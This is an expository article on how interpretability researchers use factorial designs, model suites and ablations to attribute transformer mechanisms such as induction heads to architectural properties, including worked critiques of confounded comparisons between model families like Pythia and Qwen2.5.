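# Experimental designs for attributing model behaviour to architectural properties

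## What an architectural experiment is

In an architectural experiment, researchers train several neural networks that differ in chosen design features, take the same measurement on each, and compare the results to estimate what each feature contributes. Most of these networks are transformers, the kind behind most current language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and learns to predict the next one. An architectural property is a feature the designer fixes before training, such as the number of layers. Training then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, within the limits those properties set.

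Engineers run architectural experiments to lower a model's prediction error. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what computations a trained network performs, also use them. When they find a mechanism in one network, they run these experiments to investigate which property of that network produced it, and so where else to expect it.

### A finding whose cause is open

The induction head is a good example of an interpretability finding. An attention head is a component that lets a network draw information from earlier tokens while processing the current one. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated sequences. If token A came before token B earlier in the text and A appears again, the head attends to B and makes B more probable as the next token. For example, once "Ada Lovelace" has appeared, the head makes "Lovelace" more probable after a second "Ada".

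Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token, and its output must raise the score of the token it attends to. The test is strict because grammar and memorised phrases don't help predict random tokens. Ordinary attention heads acquire this behaviour during standard training without being designed to, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out.

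Suppose a researcher finds an induction head in a twelve-layer model. The head might depend on the model's depth, width, number of heads, training corpus or random starting point, and with only one model the researcher has nothing to compare. Adding models does not help much if they all have induction heads. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) gives induction scores between 0.869 and 0.978 for eight small open models, where a random head would score about 0.011. Those scores are good evidence that induction heads are common, but they cannot show what an induction head requires, because all eight models have one.

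Olsson and colleagues found that the one-layer models they examined never formed induction heads, while those with two or more layers did. They called this contrast weak evidence on its own, because one-layer models could differ from deeper ones in many other ways.

### The parts that a designer sets

A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of *d* numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. The length *d* is the network's width, and the number of layers is its depth. Each layer usually has two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward block) processes each token's vector separately, expanding it to a larger size, the MLP width, then projecting it back to *d*.

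The attention block contains several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes a query from the current token's vector, and a key and a value from the vector of every token it can attend to. Queries and keys have a common length, the head dimension $d_h$. The head compares the query at position *t* with the key at position *τ* and converts the results into weights:

$$\alpha_t(\tau) = \operatorname{softmax}_\tau\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_\tau}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

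The softmax makes the weights positive and ensures they sum to one. The head's output is the average of the values under these weights, so a head that puts nearly all its weight on one earlier token in effect copies from it.

Designers also choose how many query heads share keys and values. In standard multi-head attention (MHA), every query head has its own key head and value head. *GQA* (2023) introduced grouped-query attention (GQA), in which each group of query heads shares one key head and one value head. GQA with a single group is the same as multi-query attention, and GQA with as many groups as query heads is the same as MHA. Designers use sharing because a model generating text keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in memory, and sharing leaves fewer of them to load.

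A model's parameter count follows from its other settings, as a small example shows. The baseline in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) has 8 layers, width 512, eight attention heads of dimension 64 and an MLP width of 1,408. Each layer's attention block has four 512 × 512 matrices (for queries, keys, values and output), or 1,048,576 weights. The layer's gated MLP has three 512 × 1,408 matrices, or 2,162,688 weights. Eight such layers have 25,690,112 weights. The table that assigns a vector to each of 50,304 vocabulary entries adds 50,304 × 512 = 25,755,648, for a total of 51,445,760. Sengupta reports 51,455,488, and the difference of 9,728 is about what the normalisation layers, which rescale vectors between blocks, would add. Half of the parameters are in the vocabulary table, whose size doesn't depend on depth.

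In this baseline, the number of heads times the head dimension equals the width (8 × 64 = 512). This is a convention, and designers can choose the three values separately. For example, Trinity Mini, described in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), has 32 heads of dimension 128, which makes 4,096, but its width is 2,048. The table compares these two models with two from the Ministral family (*Ministral 3*, 2026) and two from the Qwen family (*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, 2026).

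| Model | Depth | Width | Query heads | Key/value heads | MLP width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sengupta's baseline | 8 | 512 | 8 | 8 | 1,408 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 28 | 1,024 | 16 | 8 | 3,072 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 36 | 4,096 | 32 | 8 | 12,288 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 26 | 3,072 | 32 | 8 | 9,216 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 40 | 5,120 | 32 | 8 | 16,384 |
| Trinity Mini | 32 | 2,048 | 32 | 4 | 6,144 |

Some properties are differences in mechanism rather than quantity. A designer can restrict attention to a window of recent tokens, or replace it in some layers with a recurrent mechanism that has a fixed-size memory. One of Sengupta's variants uses recurrence in six of the eight layers.

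### Removing a part and training without it

An architectural experiment is meant to show how a property of a network affects what the network learns. Researchers can test this by training a new network that never had the component or property. This differs from an ablation, in which they switch off one component of a trained model and measure what gets worse, to find out what that component does in that particular model.

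Olsson and colleagues did both. They measured in-context learning as the gap between a model's loss (its prediction error) at the 50th token of a text and at the 500th. In models with more than one layer, this gap rose abruptly early in training, from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, the unit of loss. When they knocked out induction heads in small trained models without MLPs, almost all of the in-context learning disappeared, which shows that those models relied on the heads for it. The ablation does not show what the same networks would have learned if they had never been able to form induction heads, or why one-layer models have none.

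Their other experiment changed the architecture. An induction head has to find the token that came after an earlier A, so the key at each position must carry information about the token before it. In an ordinary transformer a head in an earlier layer puts that information there, and a one-layer network has no earlier layer. Olsson and colleagues therefore altered the keys themselves, in what they call a "smeared key" architecture:

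$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $k_j$ is the ordinary key at position *j*, *α* is a number that each head learns, and *σ* maps it to a value between 0 and 1. Each key now mixes in the key of the preceding token without needing another layer. One-layer models trained this way developed the in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models lacked, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. This result is much more informative than a comparison of one layer with two, because it suggests that the ordinary one-layer models fell short for lack of information about the previous token in the key, which a second layer normally supplies. The authors rate the evidence as medium for small models and weak for large ones, and they trained each model only once.

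Deleting a component from a trained model and training a model without it can also lead to different conclusions about that component. In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, Godey and Artzi (2026) added an output module that copies tokens directly from the context. They counted induction heads in 1.7-billion-parameter models, using a sequence of 64 random tokens repeated once. Models trained with the module had 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in models trained without it. Deleting the module from a trained model would not restore the missing heads, because the rest of the network was trained with the module present. Finding this difference therefore requires a second training run without the module.

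Ablations can be hard to interpret, even as evidence about a single model. If two heads do similar work, removing one may change little. *Reading Without a Reader* illustrates a different problem. It set the output of the top induction head to zero and compared the damage with that from 24 random heads, but switching off the MLP in the same layer did comparable or greater harm.

Some cases fall between the two kinds. The Ministral 3 models have different depths and widths, but Mistral's engineers made them by cutting down a larger trained model and training the remainder further, so their weights come from a network with another architecture. Likewise, a model with grouped-query attention may have begun as a multi-head model whose key and value heads someone averaged within each group. Neither is a clean test of what its architecture would learn from a random start. An experiment can also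 change the training signal while holding the architecture fixed. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes suppressing induction throughout training by masking part of the loss, so that the model gets no benefit from copying.

### Factors, levels and runs

The terms used to plan a set of training runs come from statistics. In an invented example, a team wants to know whether depth and key/value sharing affect the strength of induction heads. These two properties are the factors, which the experimenter sets. Each factor takes two values, called levels. The levels are 4 or 8 layers for depth, and 2 or 8 key/value heads for sharing. Everything else stays as in Sengupta's baseline.

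The response is the quantity the team measures on each trained model. It could be the highest induction score of any head. Godey and Artzi define this score as the head's average attention from a token in the repeated half of a random sequence to the token that followed its first occurrence. The team also picks three seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the random initial weights and the order of the training data, so models that differ only in their seed show how much the response varies by chance.

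| Architecture | Layers | Key/value heads | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 1, 2, 3 |

A run is one model trained at one combination of levels with one seed, so the table describes twelve runs. The table is the design, a list, made before training starts, of which combinations to train and how many times each. This design is full factorial because it includes every combination, so it can also reveal an interaction, which here would mean that the effect of depth depends on how the heads share keys.

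The team can measure several responses on the same twelve models, such as the number of heads with a score above 0.3, the in-context learning gap and the ordinary loss. Measurement usually takes little compute once the models exist. In *Design of Experiments for Screening*, a review of methods for finding the few inputs that matter among many, Woods and Lewis (2015) note that the simplest and most common practice is to analyse each response separately.

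Training is the expensive part of an architectural experiment, and the number of runs grows quickly as properties are added. A full factorial design with *k* factors at two levels each has $2^k$ combinations. Five properties (say depth, width, number of heads, MLP width and key/value sharing) make 32 architectures, and training each with five seeds takes 160 runs. A sixth property doubles the number of runs. Testing the original five properties at three levels instead of two would require 243 architectures and 1,215 runs.

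The computing time needed for 160 runs depends on the size of the models. Godey and Artzi report that each of their runs took about 50 hours on an Nvidia GH200 chip at 135 million parameters, and about 900 hours on the newer B200 at 1.7 billion. At those rates, 160 runs would take 8,000 chip-hours at the smaller size, which a university group could manage, and 144,000 at the larger size, or more than sixteen years on a single chip.

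A full design with five factors yields 32 separate estimates, but 16 of them are for the joint effects of three or more factors, which Woods and Lewis expect to matter less than the effects of single factors and pairs. A fractional factorial design uses only a chosen subset of the combinations. This causes aliasing, which means that some effects are mixed with others in a known way. Sengupta used such a design to test five on/off changes to a small language model, training 16 of the 32 combinations with two seeds each. The 32 runs used about 9.6 billion tokens of training data in total.

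### Origins in agriculture

Factorial designs are much older than neural networks. John Bennet Lawes and Joseph Henry Gilbert laid out factorial field trials in the nineteenth century at Rothamsted, an agricultural research station in England. Ronald Fisher, a statistician there, argued in 1926 that one experiment varying several factors together is more efficient than a series of experiments on one factor at a time, and he set out the method in *The Design of Experiments* (1935). His colleague Frank Yates developed much of the analysis. In 1945 David Finney showed how to run only a fraction of the combinations. His two-level fractions require the number of runs to be a power of two, but in 1946 Plackett and Burman published two-level designs that need only a multiple of four. In both field trials and training runs, each observation is slow and costly, and chance affects the result. Sengupta's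 study applies fractional designs to language-model pretraining, though it measured loss on held-out text, and one of its five changes was to the optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights, rather than to the architecture. Using such a design to explain an interpretability finding has so far only been proposed.

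## Choosing models to test generality and choosing them to find a cause

Researchers who find a behaviour in one network may want to know whether other networks show it too, or which property of the first network produced it. These questions call for different sets of models, and a set that suits one question often doesn't suit the other. Testing how widely the behaviour occurs requires a varied sample from a stated population, such as all openly released language models under ten billion parameters. Finding the cause requires models that differ in known properties, chosen so that researchers can separate the effect of each property.

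In a hypothetical example, a team finds a "bracket head" in one model, an attention head that attends from each closing bracket to the matching opening bracket. The team then looks for bracket heads in four more models, which differ in depth, key/value sharing, training text, and how they represent token position. Some learn a vector for each position, while others use rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position.

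| Model | Layers | Attention | Position encoding | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | MHA | learned | web pages |
| B | 24 | MHA | rotary | web pages |
| C | 24 | GQA | rotary | code |
| D | 6 | GQA | rotary | children's stories |

If all four models have the head, the team has some evidence that bracket heads are common but no evidence about what produces them. Similarly, finding induction heads in all eight models gave no evidence about what produces induction heads.

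Four successes out of four are also weak evidence for generality. If a share *p* of some population has the head, four models drawn at random will all have it with probability $p^4$, which is 5% when *p* is about 0.47. Finding the head in all four is therefore compatible with half of all models lacking it. Eight out of eight would raise the lower limit on *p* to about 0.69. To rule out a share below 95% by the same standard, the team would need 59 successes in a row. These figures assume random sampling, which is rare in practice.

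### The argument from variety

Researchers often draw a stronger conclusion from a varied set than a head count allows. They reason that if a finding survives many differences at once, it needs none of the things that differed. For a single property, the argument runs as follows:

1. Every model in the set has the finding.
2. Whichever level of the property one picks, at least one model in the set has a different level.
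3. If the finding needed a particular level, no model without that level could have it.

It follows that the finding does not require any particular level of the property. This inference is valid even though the models differ in several ways at once. A single model that has a bracket head but lacks rotary encoding shows that the head does not require rotary encoding, however unusual the model is otherwise. So if A, B, C and D all have bracket heads, the heads do not require rotary encoding, separate key/value heads or training on code, and six layers are enough.

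The conclusion covers only the properties that varied among the models. All four are transformers with at least six layers, so comparing them cannot show whether bracket heads need attention or a second layer. Ordinary one-layer transformers have no induction heads, but a researcher who looked only at deep models would never discover this, however much those models differed in other ways. The conclusion is also only about which properties bracket heads need, and a property they don't need may still affect them. For example, grouped-query attention might halve the strength of the head without removing it.

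The argument from variety has a less obvious gap when two properties can substitute for each other. In the smeared-key experiment by Olsson and colleagues, in-context learning developed both in ordinary two-layer models and in one-layer models with smeared keys. We can correctly infer from this variety that neither a second layer nor smeared keys is necessary on its own. But one-layer models without smeared keys did not reach the same level of in-context learning, so a network does need at least one of the two.

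Premise 1 also depends on the measurement. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers have adapted several interpretability techniques from transformers to other architectures, with varying success. A technique that works badly on one architecture can fail to detect a head that the model has.

If D has no bracket head, the team can still report on generality that three of the four models have one. The argument from variety still applies to A, B and C, so bracket heads don't need separate key/value heads or code. To find the cause, the team has to look at how D differs from the other models. Grouped-query attention cannot explain the absence by itself, since C has it too, and the same goes for rotary encoding. But D is the only model with six layers and the only one trained on children's stories, which contain few brackets. Either could be the reason, as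 could a combination (such as six layers together with grouped-query attention), a difference that the table leaves out, or an unlucky seed. The team cannot separate the effects of depth and text by taking more measurements on the same four models. It would have to train a six-layer model on web pages and a deeper copy of D on stories.

### How researchers pick their models

Most researchers start from the models that already exist. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that most of these were built to serve specific research or commercial interests, so they are not a representative sample of possible models. Even a survey of every public model would not sample that wider population.

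Software further limits the choice of models. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which introduces a toolkit for finding circuits, ran one algorithm on six models from 124 million to 2.8 billion parameters: GPT-2 Small, Pythia-1.4B, Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-2-2B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Phi-2. It chose them to span the architectural variation supported by TransformerLens, a library for inspecting transformers. This is a sensible way to show that a tool works on many models, but for a claim about circuits it restricts the population to models that TransformerLens can load, a restriction few papers would state.

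Researchers also commonly compare models from one family at several sizes. These models usually share a tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), a general design and much of their training data, but several architectural properties grow together with size. Comparing several families at one size instead holds the parameter count roughly constant but lets nearly everything else vary. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, did this with three models that each use about one billion parameters to process a token, although one of them has seven billion in total. Xu chose this size because the models had to be able to do the tasks. On one task, completing sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a book to", GPT-2 Small gave the right name only 13% of the time.

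A few groups have trained suites of models specifically for research. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) releases models in eight sizes, each trained once on a large English corpus called the Pile and once on a version with near-duplicates removed. All models trained on the same version saw the same text in the same order. *Language Model Research* (Diehl Martinez, Africa and colleagues, 2025) introduces Pico, a training and analysis framework that comes with four baseline models. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues, 2025) describes five very small models trained on a synthetic dataset of simple stories.

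| Suite | Parameters | What varies | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70M to 12B | depth 6–36, width 512–5,120, heads 8–40, learning rate; duplicates removed in the second copy | data order within a copy, batch size, about 300 billion training tokens |
| Pico | 11M to 570M | width 96–1,536, with MLP width at four times that | 12 layers, 12 query heads, 4 key/value heads, learning rate, data order, 250 billion tokens |
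| SimpleStories | 1.25M to 35M | depth 4–12, width 128–512, heads 4–8 | dataset, tokenizer, learning rate, batch size |

Pythia is well suited to testing whether a finding holds across model sizes, or when in training it appears, since each model comes with 154 checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). It is less suited to attributing a behaviour to one architectural property, because depth and width mostly increase together. The models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters come closest to differing only in width, since both have 32 layers and 32 heads, but their learning rates also differ. The suite comes in two copies with identical architectures but different training text, so comparing them isolates the effect of the data.

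Pico isolates width much better, but if its heads divide the width equally, as is usual, the dimension of each head still grows from 8 in the smallest model to 128 in the largest. Two SimpleStories models differ only in depth, with 12 and 10 layers, though a finding would have to be very sensitive to depth to change over two layers. The 11- and 5-million-parameter SimpleStories models both have six layers and differ in width and number of heads.

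Most public models also come from a single training run. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 runs to the Pythia family, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes. Researchers can use these runs to check whether a finding holds across seeds before testing whether it holds across architectures.

### What it means for a finding to carry over

Trott starts with what he calls a model instance, a single trained network defined by its architecture, initial parameters and training data. A claim about a circuit in one instance becomes general only when the researcher says which other instances it covers and in what respect, since "the same circuit" can mean several things. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary in a standard transformer, so researchers don't expect head 4 of layer 3 to do the same job in two models.

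Trott proposes five respects in which components of two models might correspond:

- **Functional:** both models have components that pass the same test of what they do.
- **Developmental:** the components appear at a similar point in training.
- **Positional:** they sit in the same layer, or at the same relative depth.
- **Relational:** they interact with other components in the same way, as an induction head does with the previous-token head that feeds it.
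- **Configurational:** they correspond to similar geometric structures in the weights or activations.

He treats function as the only one that two circuits must share to count as implementing the same function. The others indicate how far the resemblance goes, and circuits can match in one respect but differ in another. *What, Where, and How* (2026), a study of code models, found that the layers carrying code structure come early in a DeepSeek model and late in a Qwen model. The finding generalizes in function, since both models have such layers, but not in position.

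To try the scheme out, Trott looked at heads that attend to the immediately preceding token. He used nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, and measured every head at 16 checkpoints on sentences from ten English stories. For a sentence of *n* tokens, the score of head *h* is its average attention from each token to the one before:

$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i,\,i-1)$$

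Here $A_h(i, i-1)$ is the attention that the head gives, at token *i*, to token *i* − 1.

The highest score rose at almost the same time in every model, around training step 1,000, or roughly two billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all sizes and seeds accounted for 95% of the variance. Trott concludes that the timing of the heads is systematic but their location is not. In the smallest model, the heads tended to form in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others, and agreement between sizes was low.

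The similarity in timing is convincing for these models, but Trott acknowledges that the group is narrow. All of them learned from the same corpus. He also measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to predictions. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier and more strongly, but the data don't show whether the extra layers, the extra width or something else is responsible.

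Trott considers the objection that automated tools may soon find circuits in any new model within minutes, leaving little need to generalise. He replies that researchers would have many separate results and would still want to know what makes two models alike. He thinks progress will consist in mapping the design properties of models to the mechanisms that emerge in them, which is again a question about cause.

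Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, estimate whether two models share an interpretation without first stating that interpretation. They give conditions for this based on how similar the models' internal representations are. Their method could help test generality when nobody has a full account of the circuit in either model.

### A layer sweep on three models

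A claim can also turn out to be untestable in a given model. In *Gathered, Not Admitted*, Mazaheri (2026) studied the depth at which a model holds an inferred fact near the end of its prompt. Each prompt pairs four languages with four symbols, shows a passage in one of the languages, and asks for the matching symbol. The model has to recognise the language and then look up its symbol.

Mazaheri ran a model on two such prompts with different tables. At one layer, he copied the vectors for the last few tokens from the second run, the donor, into the first, and let the first run continue. If those vectors carry the donor's language in a usable form, the model should look that language up in the first prompt's table and answer with the symbol it finds there. That symbol appears nowhere in the donor's prompt, so the model cannot have copied it from there. The score is the rate of this answer minus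 the average rate of the other wrong answers. A layer sweep repeats the procedure at one layer after another.

Copying at a late layer can replace so much of the computation that the model no longer solves the task. The donor's influence is then weak evidence of where the fact is held, even if the score is high. Mazaheri therefore interprets a score only where accuracy on the original question stays above about one half.

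Qwen3.6-27B, which has 64 layers, showed no effect up to layer 33, scored 0.113 at layer 36, and scored between 0.227 and 0.400 from layer 39 to layer 45. Its interpretable layers were 36 to 42, or 0.56 to 0.66 of the way through the network. In gemma-4-31B, which has 62 layers, only layer 37 was interpretable, 0.60 of the way through. Layer 37 scored between 0.107 and 0.170, depending on which prompts Mazaheri paired.

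The third model, Llama-3.1-8B, answered only 61% of the questions correctly before any copying, where guessing would give 25%. Copying at layer 39 took Qwen from 92% to about 55%. The same loss would leave Llama at 24%, no better than guessing. In Llama, every layer with a score above zero had an accuracy of 34% or less, and the layers where accuracy stayed above 39% showed no effect. The sweep would therefore have looked uninterpretable whether or not Llama holds the fact at the same relative depth. Mazaheri calls this a limit on the scope of the design rather than evidence against the claim, which seems right. The claim held in both models that could be tested and remains untested in the third, but this restricts the result to models that are already very good at the task.

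The differences between those two models give modest evidence that the effect is general. Only every fourth layer of the Qwen model has standard attention, and the gemma model isn't a hybrid of this kind, so the effect doesn't require the hybrid layout. The evidence that the effect depends on relative depth is weaker, because the models have nearly the same number of layers (64 and 62). Layer 37 of gemma falls within Qwen's range of 36 to 42, so the models agree equally well on absolute layer number. Results from Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, could have shown whether the effect follows relative depth or absolute layer number.

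### Whether circuits recur across architectures

Studies of whether features and circuits recur across models mostly report partial agreement. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) therefore treats this recurrence, called universality, as a matter of degree. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for modular arithmetic in the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama families and found them 52% to 82% similar in structure. The paper cautions that a claim of universality would need far broader evidence.

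*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge et al., 2024) spans the widest architectural gap, comparing transformers with Mamba, a model that carries information forward in a running state instead of attending to earlier tokens. Most of the interpretable features extracted from the two were similar, and Mamba's induction circuits had an analogous structure. If the circuits are similar enough to count as the same, induction circuits do not need attention. One difference was that Mamba writes information about a token into its state at the next position. Because the whole mechanism for moving information differs between the models, this comparison cannot trace that difference to any single property of Mamba.

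*Beyond Patching* (2026) makes a closer comparison. It grouped tasks by the circuits they use and found nearly the same groups in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, but the components shared by many tasks were in later layers in Pythia. Both models have 12 layers, a width of 768 and 12 heads, so differences in these dimensions cannot explain the shift. The paper suggests that architecture and training data together, along with noisier measurements on Pythia, may explain it, but cannot determine how much each contributed.

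Xu's study, which covers four tasks in three models, reports much less agreement. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are dense, so every token passes through the same MLP in each layer. OLMoE 1B-7B is a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model with 64 smaller MLPs per layer, of which each token uses eight. Pythia was trained on the Pile, and Xu lists the other two as trained on DCLM or data aligned with it. For each task, he selected attention heads by where they attend, replaced their output with its average, and measured the change in accuracy. As a control, he repeated this ten times with random heads from the same layers.

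The sentence about Anna and Tom is an example of indirect object identification. The other tasks are to give a year later than the one in the prompt, to continue a sequence such as the days of the week, and to recall which of two people lives in which city. The table shows which group of heads mattered most in each case and how much accuracy changed, in percentage points, when that group was removed.

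| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | previous-token heads, −82 | heads attending to the subject, −32 | heads attending to the indirect object, −18 |
| Later year | task-specific heads, −69 | task-specific heads, −1 (smaller margin) | previous-token heads, −6 |
| Next in sequence | task-specific heads, −38 | task-specific heads, −81 | previous-token heads, −58 |
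| Who lives where | task-specific heads after filtering, −16 | previous-token heads, −32 | previous-token heads, −38 |

On the first task, removing the previous-token heads nearly destroys Pythia's performance but improves OLMo's by 6 points and OLMoE's by 26. *CircuitKIT* describes the circuit for this task as architecture-independent in principle, but Xu's result is strong evidence against assuming that it is.

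His broader claim is that no two of the twelve cells share the same leading group of heads at a comparable effect size. The last row fits this claim poorly, since OLMo and OLMoE both rely most on previous-token heads, with losses of 32 and 38 points. Some other cells are weak evidence. Removing random heads from the same layer costs OLMo about 58 points on the sequence task, so most of its 81-point loss may come from general damage to that layer. Pythia's result on the last task is weak for much the same reason as Llama's in the layer sweep, since Pythia names the right city only 49% of the time before any heads are removed.

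Previous-token heads lead in OLMoE on three of the four tasks. Xu proposes that MoE models build such computations on these heads because, with sparse token routing, the models need a stable way to carry information between positions. The comparison with OLMo gives this some support, since the two models have a similar design and, according to Xu, similar data. But on one of the three tasks the difference is 6 points against 5, and each model is a single training run. In an earlier experiment with six seeds of a 51-million-parameter model, Xu found that which heads did induction varied from seed to seed.

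Xu also describes two models that would separate the effects of architecture and data. If he is right, an MoE model trained on the Pile should still rely on previous-token heads, while another dense model trained on DCLM should not.

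## Why comparing models that differ in several ways does not identify a cause

Xu found that OLMoE relies on different attention heads from Pythia. The reason could be its architecture or its training text, because the two models differ in both. Statisticians call this confounding. Two possible causes are confounded in a set of models when they vary together, so that measurements on those models cannot separate their effects. The confounding is complete if each level of one cause always occurs with a particular level of the other, and partial if they only tend to occur together.

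A little algebra shows what goes wrong. Suppose a researcher compares two families of models, one with MHA and one with GQA. Let $A_i$ be 1 if model *i* has GQA and 0 if it has MHA. Let $F_i$ be 1 if the model belongs to the second family, so that *F* stands for everything else that sets the families apart, such as training text. If the effects simply add up, the response is

$$y_i = \mu + \alpha A_i + \varphi F_i + \varepsilon_i$$

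where *α* is the effect of attention type, *φ* is the effect of all the other differences, and *ε* is chance. Because every GQA model is in the second family, $A_i$ equals $F_i$ for every model, and the equation reduces to

$$y_i = \mu + (\alpha + \varphi) A_i + \varepsilon_i$$

The difference between the two family averages therefore estimates *α* + *φ*. If the difference is −20, attention type may account for all of it or none of it. Attention type may also have an effect of +10, with the other differences contributing −30. Measuring more models from the same two families makes the estimate of the sum more precise but does not separate *α* from *φ*.

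### A comparison of Pythia with Qwen2.5

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026), a recent interpretability study, has this structure. It compares three Pythia models, which use MHA, with three models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, which use GQA, and concludes that attention type predicts how concentrated a circuit is better than model size does.

Venkatesh used three tasks. The first was indirect object identification, with 500 sentences per model, measured by how much higher the model scored the recipient's name than the giver's. The second was induction on 200 random sequences, measured by the loss on the repeated token. The third was factual recall, using up to 493 facts with one-token answers, such as the capital of France. On each task, Venkatesh switched off attention heads one after another, choosing them greedily by importance, and counted how many it took to cause 80% of the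 possible damage. A low count means the circuit is concentrated in a few heads.

| Task | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Induction | over 20 | 22 | 28 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Facts this model knows | 135 | 36 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Facts all three in the family know | 135 | 50 | 93 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

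Pythia-160M did worse than random guessing on the induction task, so it had no working circuit to break, and its entry of "over 20" is not evidence of a spread-out circuit. For factual recall in Qwen2.5-0.5B, Venkatesh's table gives one ablation, but a passage in the text gives eight. This discrepancy matters because the paper describes a sudden change from eight ablations to one between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. If the table is right, the count stays at one, although the most important head moves from layer 4 to layer 0.

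The gap between the families is still large on two of the three tasks. But all the MHA models in the study are Pythia models and all the GQA models are Qwen2.5 models, and the families differ in much more than attention. The table draws on Biderman and colleagues, the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), and *Scalar Smoothness Is One Point on a Besov Spectrum* (2026), which lists several of the architectural differences.

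| | Pythia | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | MHA | GQA |
| Training text | the Pile, about 300 billion tokens | 18 trillion tokens, with added mathematics, code and synthetic text |
| Tokenizer | built on the Pile | Qwen's own, with 151,643 regular tokens |
| Order of blocks | attention and MLP in parallel | attention first, then MLP |
| MLP | ungated | gated |
| Normalisation | LayerNorm | RMSNorm |
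| Longest text in training | 2,048 tokens | 4,096 tokens, later 32,768 |

Venkatesh adds one more difference by asking the Pythia models to complete sentences and giving the Qwen models questions to answer.

Some of these are serious rival explanations. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), changing the training data of a 14-million-parameter model strengthened or weakened its induction heads, so training on sixty times as much text of a different kind could well affect the induction result. The order of the blocks might explain why Qwen's two larger models depend so heavily on layer 0. In Qwen, the input to each layer's MLP includes the attention block's output, so damage to attention in layer 0 reaches the first MLP immediately. In Pythia, the two blocks read the same input, so this damage does not affect the first MLP.

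Venkatesh concedes that the study cannot fully separate architecture from training, and that isolating the effect of GQA would require matched models trained with and without it. The paper nevertheless calls GQA the most parsimonious explanation. A single cause is simpler than several, but parsimony is a reason to reject invented causes, and the differences in the table are all known to exist.

The same pair of families can still support a claim of generality. *Scalar Smoothness* tests a rule for deciding which blocks of a network to store at higher numerical precision. The rule outperformed its competitors on Pythia and then on Qwen2.5, so the paper concludes that the rule's advantage doesn't depend on Pythia's type of attention. This argument is valid, and it is stronger because the families differ in many ways.

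### What one ablation removes

The counts for Pythia and Qwen also measure different things. According to Venkatesh's appendix, an ablation in Qwen removes a key/value head, which disables all the query heads that share it. The rankings of important heads are consistent with this, since the top five in Qwen2.5-1.5B are heads 6 to 10 of layer 0, which all share one key/value head. The other two Qwen models show the same pattern. In each Pythia model, the top five heads are in five different layers.

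One ablation therefore disables six query heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B, or half of a layer's attention, and seven in the other two Qwen models. In Pythia it disables one. Converting the results for indirect objects into query heads gives a very different picture:

| Model | Ablations | Query heads disabled | Query heads in the model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 5 | 5 | 144 | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1 | 7 | 336 | 2.1% |
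| Pythia 1.4B | 2 | 2 | 384 | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1 | 6 | 336 | 1.8% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 3 | 3 | 1,024 | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 7 | 784 | 0.9% |

At the two larger sizes, the damage required ablating a smaller share of Pythia's heads than of Qwen's. The comparison on this task is still undecided, because a single query head in the Qwen group may perform the task, and ablating the group disables the other heads too. The comparison is also undecided for induction, where the two to six ablations in Qwen could disable up to 14, 36 and 42 query heads, against 22 and 28 in the two Pythia models that can do the task. On factual recall most of the gap remains, with six or seven query heads in Qwen against 36 to 135 in most of the Pythia results. The exception is Pythia-6.9B, which lost 80% of its accuracy on its own facts after four heads were ablated.

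The head at layer 0 also probably does not belong to a circuit for any particular task. In both of the larger Qwen models, the same key/value head ranks first for indirect objects and for factual recall, as would be expected if it did early processing that nearly every task needs. Venkatesh checked for general damage by removing a random head from a middle layer, which did no harm. A better control would remove the other key/value heads in layer 0, just as Xu took his random heads from the same layers.

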